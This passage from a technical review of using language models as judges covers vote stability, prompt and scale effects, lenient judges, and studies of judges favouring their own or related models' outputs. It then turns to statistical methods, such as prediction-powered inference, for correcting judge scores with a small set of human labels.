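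More votes make a judge's verdict steadier, but each added vote helps less. In Yagubyan's data, one vote matched the judge's 50-vote majority 87% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and it took eleven to reach 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, even 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. These figures measure only agreement with the judge's usual verdict, so a strongly biased judge could still score very well.

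### Different instructions and scales

Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote two equivalent prompts and tried both on ten questions with each of two judges. The majority winner changed in 5 of the 20 cases. With only 20 votes per case, the winner would probably have changed on some close questions even under the same prompt.

Yorke's experiment included the missing baseline, which is how often outcomes change when the same instructions are rerun. Instructing GPT-4.1 to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness changed 26.9% of outcomes compared with the standard instructions, but rerunning the two versions without changes altered about 20%. The new criteria therefore account for only 6.7 percentage points.

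Stating priorities more clearly also did little to make outcomes more stable. Under the accuracy-first instructions, 19.3% of outcomes still changed on a rerun, compared with 21.2% under the standard ones. The study had no human labels, so its results can't show which instructions gave better verdicts.

Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect. It cut changes between reruns to 5.6%, but ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about four points. The shorter prompt also left out several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

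Agreement between models and humans also varies with the numerical scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when one rater is consistently higher. Agreement between the average model score and the average human score was 0.85 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.81 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.84 on the 0 to 100 scale.

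These differences are too small to justify a general rule that 0 to 5 is best. On MT-Bench, which supplied 25 of the items, the 0 to 10 scale gave the highest agreement. Across all items, the students also agreed with each other slightly less on the 0 to 10 scale, so the models may not be the only reason for its poor overall result.

The researchers also used the full benchmarks to compare each model's scores on one scale with its scores on the others. Average agreement was about 0.95 on recognising toxic text but only 0.74 on MT-Bench, where the weakest judge, Mistral-7B, reached 0.48. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat 4 out of 5 from one study as equivalent to 8 out of 10 from another.

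### Leniency and panels of judges

Some judges approve almost everything. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a project page from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes an experiment published as *Beyond Consensus* (2025). Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each then judged the feedback from all 14. The team checked the judgments against human annotations of six models' feedback. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

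A judge can have high overall accuracy despite this fault. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are valid, and a judge accepts 96% of the valid ones but rejects only 25% of the invalid ones. Its accuracy would be 89%, and it would label 94% of the outputs valid. If only 60% of another model's outputs were valid, the judge would label 88% of them valid, so a gap of 30 percentage points between the models would shrink to 6.

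A stricter judge isn't necessarily better, because it may also reject more good work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. Under the harsher prompt in *SoundnessBench*, models likewise caught many more unsound research proposals but rejected more sound ones.

A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error in estimating a model's share of valid outputs only slightly, from 17.6% to 14.8%. When each judge misses most invalid outputs, a majority can be even less likely to catch them. If each judge independently caught 25% of invalid outputs, at least eight of the 14 would catch the same one only about 1% of the time.

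The team cut the largest error to 2.8% by rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected. Under the same assumption of independence, four or more judges would object to about 48% of invalid outputs but to only 0.2% of valid ones. The best threshold depends on how lenient the judges are, so an operator would need some human labels to choose it for another task.

Other results for mixed panels are uneven. *Replacing Judges with Juries* reported in 2024 that a varied panel of smaller models outperformed a single large judge at as little as a seventh of the cost, according to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a paper on a model evaluation tool. Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes, and the eight-model panel in *LLMAdBench* did worse than one small trained model partly because its members agreed too often.

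Using a second judge can also show which conclusions depend on the first. Ayyagari listed 15 results expected from comparisons between pairs of models, based mainly on the developers' descriptions and public rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in every run, but only 8 held for every judge that compared the models.

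## Experiments on whether models favour their own writing

Self-preference means a model rates its own output, or that of a related model, higher than the output's quality warrants. It is harder to test than position bias because a researcher cannot change an answer's author and keep everything else the same. A strong model may also choose its own answers because they are better. If a model's answers are better in 70% of comparisons and it chooses them in 75%, only the extra 5 percentage points suggest bias.

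### Recognising and preferring one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model summarised 2,000 news articles. Each model was then shown its own summaries alongside those of another model or a person, and was asked to pick the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly against human ones. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

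The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a version was at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers also labelled each summary with a source, sometimes a false one. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came to prefer summaries falsely labelled as their own, but on the other set false labels had no clear effect.

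The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so it could not show how much of the models' preference for their own summaries was deserved, but it did have a partial control. If two models judge the same pairs by the same standard, and the first gives its own summaries 60% of the votes, the second should give its own 40%. Instead, the two shares added up to more than 100% for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair was biased towards its own summaries. Llama 2's judgements are weak evidence, because 89% of them reversed when the order of the summaries changed.

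### Replacing the judge's bad answer with another model's

Later researchers used questions with known answers and counted only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its competitor's was right. On one benchmark in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), each judge chose its own wrong answer in between 40% and 68% of these cases.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, saw a flaw in this method. It looks only at questions that the judge got wrong, and a judge that can't solve a problem will often fail to spot the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then

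P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

with the same right answer as the competitor both times.

Suppose a model miscalculates the speed of a train and then, as a judge, compares its answer with the right one. It gives its own answer a 45% chance of being better, and gives another model's wrong answer a 40% chance against the same right answer. The older method would count all 45 points as self-preference. The new method subtracts the 40 points that reflect the judge's difficulty with the question, leaving 5.

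Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, a share they attribute to the judges' uncertainty. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

The average hides large differences between models. When a judge was more likely to pick the other model's bad answer than its own, the result counted as a reduction of more than 100%, which pulls the average up. Larger models generally kept more of their bias. These are some results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions:

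| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60% | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62% | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 23 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43% | 1 point |

The figures for the two largest models rest on fewer than 60 cases each, because these models got few questions wrong.

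A judge might also show an excess just because it solves the question again, reaches the same wrong option and chooses the answer that matches. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The excess, averaged over mathematics, code and exam questions, was still 8 to 13 points for Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. For these models, the wording or the reasoning seems to matter as well as the final answer.

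On news summaries like those in the 2024 study, the result reversed. When their own summary was worse than a competitor's, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose it than to choose another model's summary that was also worse. The control is less convincing here because two summaries that GPT-5 judged worse than the competitor's may still differ in quality. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from later models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better.

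### Self-preference in rubric grading

Rubric grading might seem to leave little room for self-preference, since the judge only decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that each graded the output of all 12. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. Their measure is a ratio:

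share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with itself and with unrelated models. Some of the results on code:

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36 points | 20.2 |
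| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 17 points | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13 points | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 20 points | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1 point | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1 point | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because 97% of its verdicts are correct. It almost never passes other models' faulty code, so the ratio's denominator is tiny. Llama 4 Maverick has a wider gap than GPT-oss-120B but a much lower ratio, because it passes more than half of all models' faulty code.

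A high ratio can also have little effect on a model's score. GPT-5's code failed only 337 of 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures. If it had judged its own code as strictly as code from unrelated models, it would have wrongly passed about 6. The other 122 raise its pass rate by roughly 2 percentage points, from 94% to 96%.

The evidence is weaker for the instruction-following criteria. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two significantly so. GPT-5's ratio of 1.5 came from 7 wrong passes among 32 failures.

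A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at tests that both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed. As the judge, GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own failures 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. This control does not fully equalise difficulty, because two programs can fail the same test through different mistakes.

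### Comparing the two results

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dividing 1 by the ratio gives the share of a judge's wrong passes for its own work that equal leniency towards all models would explain. Roytburg and colleagues measured roughly this share, and their average of 89.6% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1. On the code tests, the share is 97% for Gemma 3 27B, 74% for Llama 4 Maverick, 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for GPT-5.

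Both studies find little self-preference in many open models and more in some of the strongest judges. They differ most on code, where Roytburg and colleagues' control removed nearly all of the bias, while the other study found a great deal in GPT-5. The choice of models probably explains much of this difference, since the judges in Roytburg and colleagues' code experiments were open models from 2024, much weaker than GPT-5. Strength can't explain all of it, because Qwen3 235B showed no bias on code. The controls also differ, since one study replaced an answer to the same question, while the other's main ratio compares failures on different tests.

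GPT-5 may be lenient towards its own code because it misreads a programming problem in the same way when it writes and when it judges. It would then miss its own bug but catch another model's unrelated one. It could also be favouring code it recognises as its own. Among nine open judges, the ratio was 1.9 for a judge's own code that it identified as such and 0.7 for the rest of its code. This fits the link that Panickssery and colleagues found, but the code a judge identifies may just be the code most typical of it, including its typical mistakes. Either cause would make the scores unfair.

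Pombal and colleagues also tested judges on HealthBench, which uses criteria that physicians wrote and no program can check. They used the majority vote of five large judges as the standard and adjusted for each judge's general leniency. After this adjustment, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. Five of the 12 judges rated themselves lower than the panel did.

Gemma 3 4B's shift of 10.9 points is the largest but the least important in practice, because few operators would choose such a small model as a judge. Both Llama models and the two smaller Qwen models also overrated Gemma by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference probably accounts for only 6 to 8 points of its shift. GPT-5's shift of 4.6 points matters more, because leading models often differ by less. Judges were especially lenient with themselves on certain criteria, including those about emergency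 referrals.

### Medical answers ranked by newer models

The newest models still favour their own answers when asked to rank a set of answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden and the order randomised. They measured bias as the average rank the seven other models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it, so that the answer stayed the same and only the judge changed.

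All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows five of them, with the average ranks worked out from the published win rates:

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Bias in places | Own answers' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
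| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The other judges also ranked Claude Opus 5's answers highest overall, which helps explain why it would look like the most biased judge on win rates alone. They placed it second on average, so its bias of 0.97 is close to the maximum possible, and the measure may understate its self-preference.

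Measuring self-preference by scores can also give the opposite result from measuring it by ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale of 0 to 5, yet ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen when a strict judge gives every answer a low score but still ranks its own near the top.

Naming the authors reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names does little to correct it. Removing the scoring criteria left the bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Judges may simply reward the qualities that their own writing has. For example, judges generally ranked longer answers higher, and doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places.

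Physicians have not finished rating the answers, so it is unclear whether a model's own ranking or the other judges' ranking is closer to an expert's. But GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 each ranked themselves between 1.0 and 1.7 on average, and they can't all be right. The bias was smaller, at 0.5 to 0.6 places, in a second test on 200 simulated consultations.

### Preference for related models

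An operator can avoid having a model judge its own output, but a judge may also favour models from the same developer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this on four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), without letting any judge evaluate its own output. They collected 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts.

Awuni and colleagues measured bias by comparing the support a family's answers received from its own judges with the support they received from other judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from Yi judges and 42.1% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points for both families. The bias was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families gives a bias of 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. Those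 figures mostly reflected quality, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst.

Using human preferences to control for quality, on the 248 items where two annotators agreed, barely changed the estimated family effect. Familiar wording may explain much of the bias. On average, a judge assigned each word or word fragment in a related model's answer about twice the probability it assigned to those in other answers. Accounting for this difference shrank the estimated effect by 61%, although this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias. More than half of the judges' verdicts reversed when the answers changed order. The researchers counted these verdicts as ties, which probably hid some of the preference.

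GPT-5 was also lenient on code from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model. It wrongly passed that model's failures about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions. All 12 favoured their own captions, and within some model families, models also favoured each other's. The method rescales the scores twice to remove differences in caption quality and judge leniency, so it shows the direction of the bias but not its size in points.

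Other studies found that judges had little or no preference for models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but a Qwen judge rated its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, found no strong tendency for leading models to pass their own family's answers more often. Changing the judges usually affected the comparison between models no more than rerunning the same judges did. The exception was using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the only judge, which also agreed least with human annotators.

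### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour another developer's model if that model was trained on the judge's writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this effect its name. This matters in practice because developers often use the same strong model to write training examples and to judge the model trained on them.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then compared these "students". Two judges see the same two students, so a difference in the students' quality can't by itself make each judge favour the one trained on its own answers.

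The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers as judges. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50%. The score is 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than 50%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
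|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large in both pairs that included Gemini and absent in the third, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Those two models may write, or judge, so similarly that neither could favour its own student. Using the same model as teacher and judge therefore doesn't always distort a comparison, but an operator can't tell in advance when it will.

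Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher and was strongest in the smallest students. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface habits such as formatting. Developers rarely publish their training data, so an operator often can't find out whether a model has learned from the judge.

### What mixed panels can fix

Researchers have also tested mixed panels of judges, such as those in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, as a remedy for self-preference. Averaging the panel's scores dilutes the bias of any one judge. If one of five judges adds 5 points to its own model's score, the average rises by only 1 point.

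Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families. On code, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's output and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On the instruction-following criteria, no judge's ratio fell by a statistically significant amount. They credit accurate members with most of the benefit, but the regression they cite predicts the average ratio of the individual members, not the panel's bias. More accurate members also had higher ratios.

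Shared errors limit these panels too. When every model had failed a criterion, the five judges still agreed more than chance would predict on which failures to pass. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones, and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, then n judges are worth

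n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, that is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to training data that developers select by a vote of several judges, where a unanimous vote can look like much stronger evidence than it is.

A panel of judges can help against self-preference even if it is no more accurate than its best member, because that member may be one of the models being evaluated. In *CAREBench*, panels with equal and unequal weights gave the same conclusions about the models, although the unequally weighted panel agreed slightly better with human annotators (a kappa of 0.55 against 0.50). Koyama and colleagues' weighted combination of judges reduced self-preference without lowering performance.

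Dilution helps only if the panel's make-up is fair, because a model with two relatives on the panel has an advantage over a model with none. In Awuni and colleagues' data, switching from a balanced panel to a different mix of families changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, though some of those changes surely reflect ordinary disagreement between judges. An operator could instead exclude every judge related to either model in a comparison. Different pairs of models would then have different judges, so the operator would also have to correct for how strict each judge is.

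## Theory: correcting a model's ratings with a few human ones

Mixed panels and better prompts reduce a judge's biases but don't remove them. Another approach is to leave the judge unchanged and correct its ratings. Annotators label a small random sample of the items, and the operator measures the judge's error on that sample, then uses a formula to remove the error from the judge's ratings of the other items. Unlike the replacement tests, which check whether an operator can do without annotators, the methods below keep the annotators and are meant to make each label more useful.

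### How judge errors change a score

Suppose a judge sorts answers into good and bad. It passes 90% of the good ones and, wrongly, 30% of the bad ones. A system whose answers are good half the time will then appear to score

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

or 60%. Collecting more judge ratings doesn't help, because their average settles at 60% and stays there.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same judge in its simulations and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true score. This judge overrates systems that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates those that are right more often. A true score of 40% appears as 54%, and one of 90% appears as 84%. The judge also shrinks every gap between systems to 0.6 of its real size, because its two pass rates differ by 0.6.

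An operator who knows both pass rates can work backwards:

true score = (apparent score − pass rate for bad answers) / (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers)

Here that is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

In practice the operator has to estimate the pass rates from the human sample, and the margin of error must include the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-labelled ones. Their corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except where the raw score was close to the true one. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction brought the average error near zero for all six models tested. But the human samples were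 small, and the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

Raw scores would rank the systems correctly if the pass rates were the same for every system. When the rates differ, the ranking can be exactly reversed, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Their example uses a judge's own answers as the key to a set of yes-or-no questions. The models under test correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong. Each of those extra right answers conflicts with the key and counts as a mistake, so the best model comes last. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key to the multiple-choice exam MMLU, on which that model is 79% accurate. The ranking of the top ten models changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

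### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, corrects the score without estimating pass rates. Its plain version is

judge's average on all items − (judge's average on the human sample − annotators' average on the human sample)

Suppose the judge passes 60% of a very large set of answers. Annotators label 200 of them and pass 107, or 53.5%, while the judge passes 130 of the same 200, or 65%. The judge's pass rate was 11.5 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 60 − 11.5 = 48.5%.

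The corrected estimate is usually more precise than the annotators' 53.5% alone, because the judge's error varies less from item to item than the human label does. In the running example, the judge passes a bad answer on 15% of items (an error of +1), fails a good answer on 5% (−1) and is right on the other 80% (0). The error has a mean of 0.10 and a mean square of 0.20, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. A human label that is 1 half the time and 0 half the time has a variance of 0.25. With m human labels and unlimited judge ratings, the variance of the estimate is 0.19/m, against 0.25/m for human labels alone. With the judge, 200 human labels give the same precision as about 263 (200 × 0.25/0.19) without it.

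The plain version gives the judge too much weight. Of the answers this judge passes, 75% are good, and so are 12.5% of those it fails. A pass therefore raises the chance that an answer is good by 0.625, while the plain version treats it as a full point. The tuned version uses the right weight:

annotators' average on the sample + 0.625 × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

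With the same numbers, that is 53.5 + 0.625 × (60 − 65), or about 50.4%. The judge passed more of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average, so the formula lowers the annotators' figure. The variance falls to

(0.25 − 0.15²/0.24) / m = 0.156/m

where 0.15 is the covariance between the judge's labels and the human ones, and 0.24 is the variance of the judge's labels. Two hundred human labels are now worth about 320.

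| Method | Variance | 95% margin with 200 human labels | Equivalent number of human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.25/m | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.417/m | ±8.9 points | 120 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 0.19/m | ±6.0 points | 263 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.156/m | ±5.5 points | 320 |

These figures assume unlimited judge ratings. With 2,000 judge ratings, the 200 human labels are equivalent to about 234 in the plain version and 303 in the tuned one.

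The error-rate correction removes the bias but gives a less precise estimate than the human ratings alone. It uses the human sample only to estimate the two pass rates and ignores the share of answers that the annotators passed, which is the most direct evidence in the sample. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that even plain prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the error-rate correction when the samples are large and random. For yes-or-no ratings, they show that the tuned version has the lowest variance possible.

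The error-rate correction can be worthwhile if the judge is very accurate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, for the correction to beat human labels alone, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right about 85% of the time when the system being rated scores near 50%, and about 93% of the time when it scores 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

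The plain prediction-powered version can also make the estimate less precise. If a judge passes answers at random, its errors have a variance of 0.5, and 200 human labels give only as much precision as 100 would without the judge. The tuned version would give such a judge a weight near zero and rely almost entirely on the annotators' average.

Researchers can use the same methods to study relationships in labelled data, for example whether one kind of author writes more hostile posts. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares prediction-powered inference with another method, DSL, on four datasets of short English or German texts. On average, both methods gave results closer to a reference analysis than a small number of expert labels alone did. DSL did better overall, but its performance varied more between datasets.

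### A limit on the savings

In the tuned version, the judge's value depends on r, the correlation between its labels and the human ones. With unlimited judge ratings, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels without a judge. In the running example r² is 0.375, which gives 1.6. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better for yes-or-no ratings, provided that the operator picks the human sample at random and uses only the scores, ignoring the content of the items.

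They then show that r² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, even unlimited judge ratings can at most halve the number of human labels the operator needs.

For example, suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the judge is also right about 90 of them. At best, the judge catches all ten bad answers, and its ten mistakes are good answers that it wrongly fails. An answer that it fails is then as likely to be good as bad, r² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the model and the judge improve at the same pace, this figure approaches 2 but never passes it.

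The ten mistakes could also all be bad answers that the judge passed. The judge would then pass every answer and save no labels, despite its 90% agreement with the annotators.

The limit matters most to a developer testing its best new model, since there may be no better model to act as judge. The limit rises when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from two to four, and with a quarter as many it rises to eight. Giving the judge an answer key or training it for the task can also raise the limit. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, judges with the correct exam answers misjudged about 3.5% of responses. If a judge had that error rate on good and bad answers alike, and the evaluated model was right 80% of the time, 200 human labels would be worth about 1,000.

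Other ways around the limit achieve less. A judge can report the probability that an answer is right instead of a yes or no. Dorner and colleagues found that this saved more human labels in their tests, but they also prove that the same limit applies to prediction-powered inference with such scores. An operator can also divide the items into groups and sample each separately. For leading models, adding a judge to that design rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

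In the paper's experiments, the savings were usually below the ceiling. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a human label was worth nearly two for some models and never more than two. On MMLU it was often worth much less. With yes-or-no scores, the savings stayed below the ceiling except when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Both judges and the models they grade have improved since then, and the limit depends on how the two compare.

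The limit does not cover a comparison between two evenly matched models, because each wins about half the time and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The correlation formula still applies, and if a judge's mistakes favour neither model, r is twice its agreement rate minus one. GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench, excluding ties, makes each human label as informative as 1.96 labels used without a judge. But when two models were close in quality, agreement was only about 70%, which reduces that figure to 1.19. A developer comparing this month's version of a model with last month's would therefore need about one-sixth fewer human labels.

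### Savings measured in machine translation

The largest test of actual savings comes from machine translation. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) used six datasets in which people had scored every translation from 11 to 17 systems. They tested 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each dataset. Some were language model judges, and others were older formulas such as BLEU, which counts the phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation.

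To compare two translation systems, people score both translations of each text, and the operator averages the differences. The share of human labels that a metric saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the human differences and the metric's differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about 25%. Even a metric that usually gives the worse translation a higher score can save labels, because the formula can give it a negative weight.

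Gao and colleagues checked this rule by repeatedly sampling the data and counting how many human labels it took to detect the better system 80% of the time, with and without each metric. The number of labels saved closely followed the rule, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 across the metrics in each dataset.

For a typical metric, though, the savings are small. The average correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 across datasets, and squaring those averages gives savings of about 3% to 6%. The true average savings are somewhat higher, because squaring each correlation before averaging gives extra weight to the best metrics. An operator would naturally choose one of those. MetricX, a modern metric, narrowed the confidence intervals much more than BLEU did.

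The metrics matched people's scores for single translations better, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.43, probably because some texts are hard for every system. A metric can correctly give low scores to both translations of a difficult sentence but still fail to show which is worse.

Having people score both systems on the same texts often reduces variance more than adding a typical metric does. Gao and colleagues calculated that using different texts for each system would raise the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. An operator with a small budget should improve the design of the human study before adding a judge.

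GEMBA prompts a language model to score translations. Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals from its scores were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

Very small human samples can also produce too many false positives. In simulations with 20 human labels and two equally good systems, the standard test for prediction-powered estimates found a significant difference up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the differences, kept the rate close to 5%.

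### Length bias in rankings without human labels

Some operators try to correct a judge without any human labels. They rank answers from pairwise comparisons, add each answer's length to the ranking model, and estimate how strongly length affects the verdicts. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons contain no information about the strength of this effect.

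In the usual model, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on

(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

where c is the strength of the length bias. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1 on the model's scale. The long answer may be better by 1, with no length bias. The two may be equally good, with length adding 1. Or the short answer may be better by 1, with length adding 2. All three explanations predict the same verdicts. The same is true of a whole set of answers, because any change in c can be offset by adjusting each answer's quality in proportion to its length.

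Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. The model fitted the data equally well whatever the value of c, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

The software still reports a value for c, but only by assuming that quality and length are unrelated. The correction helps when that assumption is roughly true. In one test, the researchers wrote 30 answers whose quality was unrelated to their wordiness, and used judges to find the best five. The correction raised the share of the best five that Llama 3.1 8B found from 50% to 82%. On two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar, the correction made the rankings worse because it removed real differences in quality along with the bias. It also made little difference for the strongest of the 15 judges, which had hardly any of this bias.

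The operator can still detect position bias by swapping the order of the items in a comparison, and can test for length bias in a similar way. If the operator writes the same content in a short and a long version, both have the same quality, so any preference between them must come from the wording.

The alternative is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten labelled answers, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials, although Xu and colleagues put the upper limit on the true rate of such failures at 6%.

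The proof assumes that every answer has its own quality value. If a ranking of whole models instead gives each model a single value across many answers of different lengths, the data do determine c. But this requires assuming that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, which is often untrue.

### When the human sample comes from different data

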